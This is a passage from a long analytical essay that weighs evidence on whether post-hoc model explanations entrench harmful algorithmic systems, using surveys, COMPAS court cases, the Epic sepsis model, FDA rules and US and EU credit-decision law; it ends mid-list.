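People can also be wrong about whether an explanation helped them. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two tools to look for common problems in data and models, then surveyed 197 more. Participants often trusted the tools too much, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

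One tool displayed SHAP values, and the other displayed an additive model like the one in the asthma example. Data scientists can therefore misread an interpretable model too, so replacing an opaque model with an interpretable one would not remove the need to train people to read the charts.

Moshkovitz and colleagues cite this study as a reason for caution about their own survey, because practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. They add that people who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

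In an online study, Krishna and colleagues asked data scientists how they would decide which explanation to believe when methods disagree, and found that many relied on ad hoc rules of thumb. Eight of the 34 people in the later survey said they had not known which method to choose, and nine had not known how to set its parameters.

This leaves room for abuse. A data scientist who needs a committee's approval could run several methods and present whichever explanation looks most sensible. Neither study reports anyone doing this, though people probably wouldn't volunteer it in a survey.

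### Financial firms in the UK

The Bank of England and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how financial firms treat customers, regularly survey firms about AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) covers 118 firms, including 50 UK banks, and gives figures on explanation methods. Three-quarters of the firms were using AI.

Of the firms using AI, 81% used some explanation method. The most popular were feature importance, a general ranking of a model's inputs (72%), and SHAP (64%). More than half of the firms used at least three methods. 88% of firms using AI tracked measures such as accuracy, so at least 69% did both. These firms had not simply replaced measurement with explanations, although they may have measured accuracy only on data that resembled their training data.

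The survey also asked how well firms understood the AI they used. Among those using AI or planning to, 34% claimed complete understanding and 46% partial understanding. By these percentages, about 72 firms used explanations but only about 34 claimed complete understanding, so dozens of firms used explanations and did not think they fully understood their systems.

This is some evidence against the idea that explanations create false confidence. But firms were still using systems they only partially understood. The figures also cover every kind of AI, and firms rated 62% of their uses as low importance and 16% as high importance. A firm that explained its fraud detector but not its credit model would still count as using explanations. The Bank of England does not report who read the explanations or what they did afterwards.

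The regulators published their next edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), in October 2026. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 196 firms responded and 105 of them completed the full survey. The share of firms using AI was 86%, but the regulators cautioned against direct comparison with earlier years because the respondents and scope had changed.

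Wraight (2026), in *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*, reports that outside suppliers provided 53% of the systems that firms considered most important, up from 35% in 2024. While 77% of respondents reported deep knowledge of the systems they had developed themselves, only 24% reported it for suppliers' systems. For suppliers' systems, 81% relied on contracts and assurances from the supplier.

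A firm that accepts a supplier's assurances needs no post-hoc explanation to keep using a model it doesn't understand. This supports Rudin's complaint about secrecy but weakens the claim that explanations keep such models in place. However, the assurances might include explanations, and a supplier has an incentive to choose flattering ones.

Opacity seems to deter some buyers. Among respondents, 34% named limited transparency as a major constraint on using suppliers' AI. If a supplier could overcome that objection with SHAP charts, the charts could help entrench the supplier's model, but a buyer could also use them to find a reason to reject it. The survey results that Wraight and DIGIT report do not show how often either happens.

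Firms' own risk reviewers may be harder to reassure. The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) describes three meetings that the Bank held with banks and insurers in late 2025 to understand what constrained their adoption of AI. QA Financial's *BoE sharpens focus on AI governance and testing in financial services* reports that firms said their internal risk teams remained cautious about AI. Any explanations those teams had seen had therefore not removed their doubts. However, the Bank had asked about obstacles, and managers who want to use more AI have an incentive to describe their reviewers as an obstacle.

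### Bank executives who would accept less transparency

In June and July 2026 the research company FT Longitude surveyed 300 banking executives in 31 countries. SAS and Microsoft sponsored the survey. Both companies sell AI software, and SAS also sells risk and compliance products, so they benefit if banks conclude that their controls are inadequate.

*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports that 63% of the executives in the survey would be willing to use a model with little or no transparency if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable one. *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports only that they would be willing to consider such a model.

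On either wording, this counts against a simple version of the claim that post-hoc explanations keep harmful practices in place. If about 189 of the 300 executives would accept a profitable model without an explanation, removing explanations might not lead them to drop it. An explanation could decide whether the other 111 accept the model, but nobody knows whether a post-hoc one would be enough.

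The question also leaves out how much better the opaque model would have to be. An executive might give up transparency to avoid a hundred defaults but not to avoid three. And "explainable" could mean either an interpretable model or an opaque one with SHAP values attached. We can't tell from the 63% figure which of the two these executives would choose if both performed equally well.

Other answers suggest that many models are never reviewed, and so don't need an explanation to pass review. Only 18% of the executives said their bank had fully working governance processes for AI models. EconoTimes reports that 92% said at least one AI model ran outside their bank's formal governance, while Gibson describes these models as large language models. On average, executives estimated that 20% of their bank's models were outside formal governance.

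Regulation still holds banks back in some areas. When asked why they limited autonomous decisions by AI, 77% of the executives cited regulatory or compliance concerns and 79% cited a lack of trust in the quality of their data. A regulator that accepted poor explanations could remove the regulatory constraint even if no model had improved.

### Clinicians and explained alerts

Interviews with clinicians give more detail on how people reason about explanations, but involve far fewer participants. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units between February and July 2024. The clinicians discussed a prototype that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's condition is likely to set off an alarm.

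The researchers showed them two real cases in which the warning had been correct. Each case came with explanations from two methods, each listing the three factors that had contributed most. In one case, the first method put the vital sign that later triggered the alarm at the top of its list, and the second method left it out. In the other case, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

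The clinicians did not worry much about these disagreements as long as the warning was accurate. Six trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse said she would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would examine the patient anyway. Twelve said an alert with an explanation should prompt them to review the patient and consider other information.

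That attitude is sensible in intensive care, where a nurse can check on the patient directly. But the clinicians saw only correct warnings, so their answers do not show how they would respond to a convincing explanation of a false alarm. In the experiments on diagnosis, many people followed the model's wrong predictions.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when clinicians first encounter a tool, and matter less as they learn from experience whether it is useful. This could help entrench a tool that later becomes unreliable. Good explanations might help a hospital's staff accept it, but few people would still be reading them by the time its performance slipped, for example because the hospital's patients had changed. However, the researchers interviewed each of the 14 clinicians only once, and none had used an AI-driven tool at work, so the conclusion rests on how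 the clinicians expected to behave rather than on how their behaviour changed.

*Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (Kelly, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with psychologists involved in a pilot at an online clinic in Denmark, held while they tried a model on invented patient records. The model used questionnaires to estimate which of four treatments, such as treatment for depression or panic disorder, would suit a patient. It showed how uncertain each estimate was and which answers counted for and against it.

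These explanations helped the psychologists trust the model, especially when they resembled clinical reasoning. But the psychologists would rely on it only for low-risk work, such as screening patients before an interview, and only with safeguards such as a warning about suicide risk. They also wanted ongoing data on its performance. In this pilot, explanations increased trust, but the psychologists still wanted restrictions and testing. The study did not interview the clinic's managers about what they would have decided.

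### The question missing from the surveys

None of these surveys and interviews reports whether an organisation would have dropped, restricted or retested a particular model if nobody had been able to explain it, which would be a direct test of entrenchment. FT Longitude's question comes closest, but it concerns a hypothetical choice between two models. The UK figures show how common explanation methods are, and Moshkovitz and colleagues' figures show what people hoped to achieve with them, but neither set counts the models that were kept after a review because of an explanation.

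In a useful survey, researchers would ask about one real model at a time. They could ask which interpretable models the organisation had tried, what the reviewers saw before they approved the opaque one, and whether anyone had objected. They would also need to ask about abandoned models, because if explanations mainly help organisations find and reject bad models, a survey that covers only models still in use will miss most of the benefit.

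Even then, the answers would depend on memory and honesty. One person usually answers for a whole firm and may not know why a committee made its decision. A manager is unlikely to admit that an attractive chart got a weak model approved. Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the UK survey is voluntary. Firms with the weakest controls have the most reason not to take part.

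Test reports and committee minutes from the time of the decision would be better evidence than anyone's recollection, and supervisors could obtain them more easily than academics. In October 2025, UK supervisors met senior risk staff from 21 firms to discuss validation, explainability and the oversight of suppliers' AI, according to QA Financial. They could ask the same firms for the records of every model that a reviewer had challenged, including the explanation the reviewer saw and what happened to the model next.

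## Case records from courts and hospitals

Organisations rarely publish the minutes of meetings where they approved a model, but courts publish their rulings, and hospitals sometimes publish tests of software they have bought. These records can show what went wrong with a model, whether anyone had an explanation of it at the time, and whether that explanation helped keep the model in use.

### A questionnaire with secret weights

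Northpointe, now called equivant, sells COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to courts, prisons and jails. Staff fill in a questionnaire from a person's criminal file and an interview. In a draft study of a New Mexico jail, *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center*, Severson (2026) counts 137 questions and 43 scales. Some scales predict behaviour, and others identify needs that a programme might address. Scores on the risk scales run from 1 to 10, and users typically treat 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

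Northpointe has published the inputs to each risk scale but not their weights. The scale for violent reoffending, for example, has five inputs: history of violence, history of noncompliance, problems with work or education, current age, and age at first arrest. An outsider can therefore learn that age affects the score, but not by how much.

People disagree about which factors most affect the risk scores, a question they could settle quickly if they had the weights. A company guide from 2015 says the scores rest largely on criminal history, but Rudin, citing a later analysis, says they do not seem to depend heavily on it.

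Secrecy can also hide what a score leaves out. According to Rudin, COMPAS doesn't include the seriousness of the current charge. Judges are supposed to consider it themselves, but she suspects that many don't know this.

COMPAS is opaque because it is secret, not because machine learning made it too complicated to follow. Nobody in the cases below received a LIME or SHAP explanation of a score. COMPAS is therefore more direct evidence of harm from opacity than of harm from post-hoc explanations.

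### What a 1% error rate does to a long form

If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, as Rudin supposes, and mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake on a form with 130 entries is

$$1 - 0.99^{130} \approx 0.73$$

The same formula gives the share of faulty forms for other lengths:

| Entries on the form | Forms with at least one mistake |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3% |
| 5 | 5% |
| 30 | 26% |
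| 130 | 73% |

The 1% error rate per entry is an assumption, and 73% is the share of forms with a mistake, not the share of people with a wrong score. A mistake changes a risk score only if the score is calculated from that entry. If each of the violence scale's five inputs were a single entry, only 5% of violence scores would use a faulty entry. The true figure is probably higher, because an input such as "history of violence" is likely to combine several answers.

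Using many inputs leads to errors on the forms whether or not the model is interpretable. A scorecard with 130 published weights would have just as many faulty forms as COMPAS. But a prisoner who found a mistake on the scorecard could add up the points again and show how much the mistake had changed the score.

### The parole of Glenn Rodríguez

New York's parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole in 2016, although he had a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017), a New York Times opinion article by Rebecca Wexler, attributes the denial to a high COMPAS score. Rodríguez found a mistake in one of the answers on his form. Because he didn't know how the answers were weighted, he couldn't explain how the mistake affected his score or persuade anyone to correct it. In 2017 he went back to the board with the same score, argued for parole despite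 it, and won. He left prison in mid-May.

In a longer article quoted by The Society Pages, Wexler identifies the answer as the evaluator's response to Question 19 on New York's form: "Does this person appear to have notable disciplinary issues?" The form counted the official disciplinary record separately, so this question added the evaluator's opinion.

Rodríguez compared his results with those of other prisoners. One man's answers differed from his only on question 19. Another prisoner had a "yes" for that question, and his score fell from 8 to 1 when an evaluator changed it to "no".

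Rodríguez had in effect built a counterfactual explanation by hand. It didn't prove what his own score would have been with a different answer, because the same answer might count for less on a different form. Someone with access to the software could have found out by changing the answer and rerunning his form, without revealing any weights. A post-hoc explanation would have helped him, and its absence may have kept him in prison longer.

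An explanation might still not have been enough. According to the longer article, he managed to show that the mistake was significant, yet nobody corrected the score before his second hearing. He also needed someone with a duty to correct it. Publishing the weights would not have given anyone that duty, and question 19 would still have been a matter of opinion.

Meanwhile, New York's courts and regulations had made the score hard to avoid. *Parole Board Should Have Used Risk Assessment Instrument* (Freeman, 2013) summarises an appeal ruling that found no justification for the board's failure to use COMPAS at an October 2011 hearing. A document from the New York State Unified Court System quotes a rule that the board "shall be guided by" risk and needs scores from a periodically validated instrument. If the board denies release against those scores, it must name the scale it departed from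 and give a reason specific to the case.

That rule helps prisoners with low scores but not those whose scores are high by mistake, because a denial then agrees with the score and the board has no departure to justify. The weights also stayed secret. In Fordham Law News' *Times Union* (2023), the law professor Martha Rayner criticised the lack of transparency about the version of COMPAS used in parole decisions. The rule and the ruling gave the board strong reasons to keep using COMPAS, and neither depended on an explanation of how the tool worked.

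### Two findings in ProPublica's analysis

In *Machine Bias*, ProPublica (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared the COMPAS scores of over 7,000 people in Broward County with the new charges they faced within two years. The article reported two kinds of finding, and the dispute is easier to understand if we consider them separately.

Of the people COMPAS rated as likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again within two years. Of those it predicted would commit a violent crime, only 20% did. It wrongly flagged black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. It also rated white reoffenders as low risk more often than black reoffenders.

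The other was a statistical model of the scores that allowed for criminal history, later offending, age and gender. In that model, black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher risk score for any crime and 77% more likely to get one for violent crime.

Rudin objects that a linear model can make a pattern in age or criminal history look like an effect of race, but this objection applies only to this second finding. Counting the mistakes requires only the scores and the later arrests, not a theory of how COMPAS works.

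The data error Barenstein found also affects some of ProPublica's figures more than others. Removing the surplus reoffenders would lower the 61% figure but should not change the rate of false flags, which covers only people who did not reoffend.

Northpointe disputed the analysis and defended its score's accuracy. Its main reply was that a given score meant about the same risk for black and white defendants. Even if that is true, one group can still be wrongly flagged at a higher rate, as the invented example below shows. In both groups, 60% of the people flagged go on to reoffend, and 60% of those who reoffend were flagged.

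| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged, and reoffend | 300 | 180 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 200 | 120 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 17% |

The gap in the last row comes from the groups' different rates of reoffending. In 2017 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect score cannot equalise both the share of flagged people who reoffend and the rates of the two kinds of error. People therefore have to decide which kind of equality matters more, even if the weights are published. The rule lists from CORELS, which anyone can read, also wrongly flagged black defendants more often.

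This episode is evidence against the claim that post-hoc explanations keep harmful practices in place. ProPublica's account of what drives the scores may well have been wrong, but it drew attention to COMPAS and gave critics grounds to attack it. Within two months, a state supreme court had cited the investigation. ProPublica also published its data, so Barenstein could find the mistake.

### Warnings in place of disclosure

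Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Prosecutors said he had also been the driver in a drive-by shooting, which he denied. The COMPAS risk assessment rated him high risk on all three of its measures, which were misconduct before trial, reoffending in general and violent reoffending. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's record and the risk assessment, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five under supervision.

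Loomis argued that the secret weights denied him the right to a sentence based on accurate information. FindLaw's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* reproduces the court's 2016 ruling against him. The court pointed out that he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in his report, including how many times police had arrested him (12). He could also argue that other facts made the score wrong. The court cited the company's guide for the claim that the scores rest largely on criminal history, which Rudin doubts.

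The list and the guide served as an explanation, though nobody had computed them from the model. Loomis could learn from them some of what went into the score, but not how much each answer counted. If he had found a mistake, he would have been in the same position as Rodríguez. Of these court records, this case comes closest to what Rudin fears, because judges accepted a partial account of a model instead of disclosure, and the model stayed in use.

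Besides the partial account, they relied on the sentencing judge's statement that the score had merely corroborated other findings and that the sentence would have been the same without it. That statement is itself a reason given after the fact, and nobody can check it against how the judge actually decided.

The ruling also shows how little the court knew about the score. Loomis said COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state said the score only compared men with men and women with women. The two sides could not settle the point because the method was secret. The court approved the use of gender anyway, reasoning that it made predictions more accurate.

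In place of disclosure, the court required any pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to warn the judge that:

- the company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and determines scores;
- the score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation study on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk;
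- users must constantly monitor such tools and adjust them as populations change.

The second warning told judges that no one had completed a test of whether COMPAS worked in Wisconsin, four years after the state's corrections department chose it as the statewide tool in 2012. The court could have stopped judges from using the scores until someone finished a test, but it let them continue with the warning.

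A warning that a score may be too high for minority defendants is hard to act on, because the judge doesn't learn from it how much to subtract, or whether to subtract anything in the case at hand. Clinicians in Jabbour's trial often followed biased predictions even when a heat map highlighted the irrelevant cue, and a general warning gives a judge less information than the heat map gave those clinicians.

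The court also barred judges from using the scores to decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and required them to give independent reasons for the sentence. Judges may treat a score as one factor in deciding whether a person can be supervised safely in the community. In practice these questions overlap, because a judge who decides that someone cannot be supervised safely there has few options except prison.

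Supporters and critics of COMPAS could both present the Loomis ruling as favorable to them. ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) opened with the warning labels the court required. equivant's *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* announced that the court had affirmed the use of COMPAS in sentencing. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

### COMPAS after ten years of criticism

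COMPAS remains widely used, in hundreds of US jurisdictions according to Severson. The Wisconsin Department of Corrections describes it on its *COMPAS* page as its tool for assessing risks and needs and planning each case, and says in a later report that staff use it from intake onwards.

California's experience with COMPAS shows that a bad test result can have little effect. According to the Loomis ruling, a 2007 study for the state's prison department found no sound evidence that COMPAS predicted reoffending among its prisoners, and its authors could not recommend using the tool for individuals. In a 2010 study, the scale for general reoffending had a value of 0.70, which met the conventional standard, but the violence scale fell short.

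The department has used COMPAS for at least a decade, according to KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026). State officials reported in 2025 that California had no high-risk automated systems, but in June 2026 they listed six, including COMPAS. An institution that hasn't told the public it uses a model doesn't need an explanation to reassure the public about it.

A low score doesn't guarantee release in California, either. San Quentin News' *Prisons block artificial intelligence use for parole suitability* cites a 2023 Vera Institute of Justice review of 168 hearings, which found that most people denied parole had low COMPAS scores. Parole officials can evidently disregard the score, at least when it favours the prisoner.

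A more recent study by Severson tested a different prediction. The jail in Bernalillo County, New Mexico, uses COMPAS to assign people to minimum, medium or maximum security. The study compared those levels with recorded rule-breaking during 40,170 stays between 2021 and 2024.

| Security level | Stays with any infraction | Average stay | Infractions per 1,000 people held for 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
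| Minimum | 9.9% | 21.9 days | 235 |
| Medium | 16.6% | 38.6 days | 240 |
| Maximum | 26.6% | 63.2 days | 276 |

The first column of figures makes the tool look useful partly because people at higher security levels stay in jail longer, which gives them more time to break a rule. The minimum and medium groups have nearly the same infraction rate per day in jail. The ranking accuracy was 0.585, compared with 0.5 for guessing, though sorting people into only three levels probably lowers that figure. In a separate analysis that adjusted for length of stay, the odds of an infraction were still 1.56 times the minimum group's for medium security and 2.35 times for maximum.

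Severson did all this without access to the model's weights. When the weights are secret, outsiders cannot see why a score is high, but anyone with the scores and the outcomes can measure how well the scores predict those outcomes, as Wisconsin could have done before 2016.

States are still adopting new scores. Cartwright (2026) reports in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* that Michigan planned to start testing a new prisoner classification system on December 1, 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30% more accurately, but they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated that figure. The pilot at selected prisons is at least a chance to test the claim before wider use.

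An explanation may also be of little use to the person scored. ProPublica reports that TIGER, a risk score that affects parole in Louisiana, is based on factors that prisoners cannot change and does not take into account efforts at rehabilitation. A prisoner given an accurate explanation of a high score would still not learn how to lower it.

### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known hospital case is a score that Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, built into its software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score came from a form of logistic regression, so the calculation was a weighted sum of facts about the patient. Like COMPAS, the model was opaque mainly because Epic did not publish it.

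Hundreds of hospitals had the model before outsiders tested it on a large scale. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a validation study covering 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, gives the study's main result, a ranking accuracy of 0.63. Epic had reported between 0.76 and 0.83. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues examined, the results were:

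| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| Patient had sepsis | 843 | 1,709 |
| Patient did not have sepsis | 6,128 | 29,775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases, and only about one in eight of its alerts was correct. It also added little to what staff already knew, since only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received antibiotics promptly.

Because the model was a weighted sum, a screen could have listed exactly which measurements had raised a patient's score. But even a completely accurate list would have been a poor guide to the model's faults. Many patients without sepsis have a fast pulse or a fever, so the reasons for a false alarm could look sensible. The 1,709 missed cases produced no alert to explain. Wong and colleagues compared scores with outcomes and did not study what reasons clinicians saw or how they responded to them.

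Sánchez observes that routine use had not revealed the problem. A doctor who sees one alert at a time can't tell how many cases the model is missing. To find out, someone has to collect the outcomes of thousands of patients, as Wong and colleagues did.

Epic released a revised version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to the medical news site STAT, the company changed its definition of when sepsis begins and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. In giving that advice, Epic conceded the main point of the Michigan study, that a model that is accurate at the hospitals where it was developed may not be accurate elsewhere. Retraining in effect produces a new model, which needs to be tested separately.

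Later studies of the original model had mixed results. Fahad Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, reported in 2024 that its ranking accuracy was close to chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had begun to suspect sepsis. Much of its apparent accuracy had come from signs that doctors were already acting. But Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues found in a randomised trial in a Cleveland emergency department, published in 2022, that patients received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when staff received the model's alerts and 3.0 hours when they did not. A weak predictor can still speed up treatment if a hospital organises a good response to it.

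The Michigan studies do not suggest that an explanation kept the model in place. Hospitals relied on Epic's own accuracy figures, rather than any account of the model's reasoning, in place of an independent test.

Inspecting a model can sometimes expose a fault that accuracy figures don't show. Abgrall, Holder and colleagues (2024), in *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?*, describe a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large research database. Inspection showed that a visit from a priest was a strong predictor. The link was real in those records, but the predictions could go wrong at a hospital with different practices around religious visits. Abgrall and colleagues want clinicians to know how a model performs in real clinical settings and how it compares with simpler, more interpretable ones. A hospital would have learned more about Epic's model from either kind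 of information than from a list of reasons beside each alert.

### American rules on reasons and tests

Under US law, an explanation can take the place of testing for some medical software. Since 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act has exempted some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software. Software that analyses medical images cannot qualify. A developer that gives doctors reviewable reasons and meets the other conditions may never have to show the FDA evidence that its product works.

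The condition is based on the assumption that clinicians who can see the reasons for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. The experiments on explanations provide little evidence for this, especially when people are in a hurry.

The FDA's guidance has limited the exemption. In 2022 the agency recommended that developers describe in plain language the software's logic, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. It also classed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as a medical device, although Epic's original sepsis model had already spread without FDA authorisation. A revision in January 2026 relaxed the agency's policy on some software, including certain tools that offer a single recommendation. The agency can't remove the condition that health professionals be able to review the basis for a recommendation, because Congress set it.

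In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks developers of AI that counts as a medical device to describe the model and its training data, report performance for different groups of patients, and plan how to monitor the device after sale. The FDA does not treat a post-hoc explanation as a substitute for the performance results.

In a 2024 study, Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%) of 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised. They did not count how many of those devices came with explanations, so their figures cannot show whether explanations had made up for the missing data. Many of the gaps could instead be due to the authorisation route that Babic and colleagues describe, which requires only substantial equivalence to an older product.

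Explanations are more likely to replace tests under the exemption for decision support, but this is also harder to study. Developers generally judge for themselves whether their software qualifies, and they do not have to notify the FDA when they decide it does. If a company skipped a trial because its software showed doctors a list of reasons, the FDA would have no application on file for researchers to count.

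## Credit decisions and the legal duty to give reasons

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) has required lenders in the United States to give refused applicants specific reasons, whatever kind of model they use. A lender that can't truthfully say why its model refused somebody has to change the model or break the law, but it can keep the model if a regulator accepts a poor explanation.

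Credit is therefore the closest thing to a test of whether post-hoc explanations keep harmful practices in place. In most settings, nobody knows what an institution would have done without an acceptable explanation, but a lender would have been legally required to stop using the model.

### From a score to a letter

Lenders call the letter an adverse action notice. They generally have 30 days to send it after receiving a complete application, and they must also send one when they close an account or cut a customer's credit limit. For credit scores, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the rules, suggests choosing as reasons the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average of a comparison group. That group may be people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, or all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives substantially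 similar results.

The commentary doesn't mention SHAP, but a SHAP value also compares one case with a baseline, so a lender with an opaque model can follow much the same procedure:

1. Choose the comparison group.
2. Calculate each feature's share of the gap between the applicant's score and the group's average score.
3. Set aside the features that helped the applicant, and rank the others by size.
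4. Take the largest few. The commentary says that more than four reasons are unlikely to help.
5. Put each one into words.

Suppose a lender requires 60 points and refuses an applicant who scores 48. For simplicity, assume her score is the sum of separate points for five facts, though the lender keeps the points secret. The SHAP value for each fact is then her points for that fact minus the group's average.

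| Fact | Applicant's points | Average, just above the pass mark | Average, all applicants | Gap from those just above | Gap from all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 13 | 18 | -3 | -8 |
| Debt | 8 | 14 | 15 | -6 | -7 |
| Length of credit history | 6 | 11 | 10 | -5 | -4 |
| Missed payments | 14 | 12 | 16 | +2 | -2 |
| Recent applications for credit | 10 | 12 | 15 | -2 | -5 |
| Total | 48 | 62 | 74 | -14 | -26 |

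If the lender lists two reasons, a letter based on the first comparison would list debt and length of credit history, and one based on the second would list income and debt. Her record of missed payments counts in her favour in one comparison and against her in the other. Both letters would be accurate, although the model and the applicant are the same. With four reasons, the two letters would list the same facts in a different order, so the choice of baseline matters most when the letter is short.

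She can't tell from either letter what changes would be enough to pass. If her debt and credit history matched the average for people who narrowly passed, she would gain 11 points and still fail by one.

The second step is harder with a real opaque model. When features interact, the shares also depend on how the software fills in the values it treats as unknown. Many developers use the training data as the baseline, but a lender's training data often cover only people who got loans, which matches neither of the two groups described in the commentary.

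The last step can also introduce errors, because a model may have hundreds of inputs and somebody has to decide how to group them under headings such as "debt".

### What the reasons have to match

Under the CFPB commentary, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason, such as the age of a car in the commentary's example, even if the applicant wouldn't understand why it matters. If the score doesn't settle the application and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the score and the officer's review, so a list of SHAP values for the score would leave out the officer's reasons.

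This requires fidelity only in a narrow sense, because the lender has to name the right factors but doesn't have to say how or why they counted. The lender can cite "length of residence", for example, without adding that the residence was too short. In the earlier example of a secret income rule, an explanation that named postcodes would be unlawful, but one that named income would be acceptable even if it got the threshold wrong, because the letter doesn't have to mention a threshold.

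An opaque model can therefore satisfy the law if the lender has a reliable way to find the factors behind a decision. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders that they could not use a complex algorithm if it left them unable to give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding their own model was no defence.

A footnote in the circular said that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, and that this may be impossible for less interpretable models. Much of the footnote matches Rudin's argument. A lender that took it seriously would have had to run tests like those in FinRegLab's study.

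In 2023 the bureau released a second circular, later published in the Federal Register (2024), on how lenders word their reasons. If a lender's model rejected people because of their profession, giving the reason "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender treated profession as a guide to future income. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where they shopped could not just write "purchasing history" and would probably have to give details such as the type of shop or the goods.

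A faithful attribution can still lead to a misleading reason. In the profession example, the software might correctly rank profession first, but the lender could lose that information by ticking the nearest box on the form.

### What survived the withdrawal of the circulars

The bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents, and lists them on the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page. In its notice in the Federal Register (2025), it gave general reasons for the whole batch and did not argue that either circular had misread the law. The bureau said it now wanted guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, was cutting back its enforcement, and saw no reason for companies to have relied on non-binding documents. It added that the withdrawals were not necessarily final.

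The circulars had never created duties of their own, so the duties they described remain:

| Rule | Where it stands now |
|---|---|
| Give specific, principal reasons for a refusal | In force, in ECOA and its regulation |
| Describe the factors the lender actually used | In force, in the official commentary |
| Don't just tick the closest reason on the sample form | In force, in the appendix with the sample forms |
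| A model's complexity is no excuse | Circular withdrawn, but the regulation has no exception for complex models |
| Validate post-hoc explanations | Circular withdrawn, and the commentary has no equivalent sentence |

A court could still infer the last rule from the word "accurately". But lenders no longer have a federal statement that SHAP values need checking before they go into a letter, and they have less reason to fear that the bureau will check them. State attorneys general, other federal agencies and refused applicants can still bring cases, but an applicant would struggle to prove that a reason was false, because she usually has only the letter.

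Burlingham notes in *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Scale Back ECOA Protections* that federal banking agencies have also adopted a more flexible approach to how banks manage model risk. Rudin's premise that the law will accept any explanation is wrong about the text of American credit law, though closer to the truth about how it has been enforced since 2025.

### Two credit scores before Europe's top court

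In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. For years it was unclear whether that right covered a credit score from an outside agency.

A woman known in the court papers as OQ was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and outlined its method but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual decisions.

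In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the German court pointed out that a refused applicant could be left with nobody to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing and the lender didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU held that producing the score counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Boardman explains in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the legal duties therefore fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

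The second case concerned what a credit agency has to tell people. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit too poor. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this was not enough, but the authority enforcing the ruling decided that the company had already complied, although it had told her nothing more. The case then went to a Vienna court, which, according to the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), found clear signs that what the company had told CK was untrue. The score it had disclosed indicated very good credit, yet the assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month, so the authority had accepted an explanation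 that apparently did not describe the decision.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive:

- the personal data that went into each factor;
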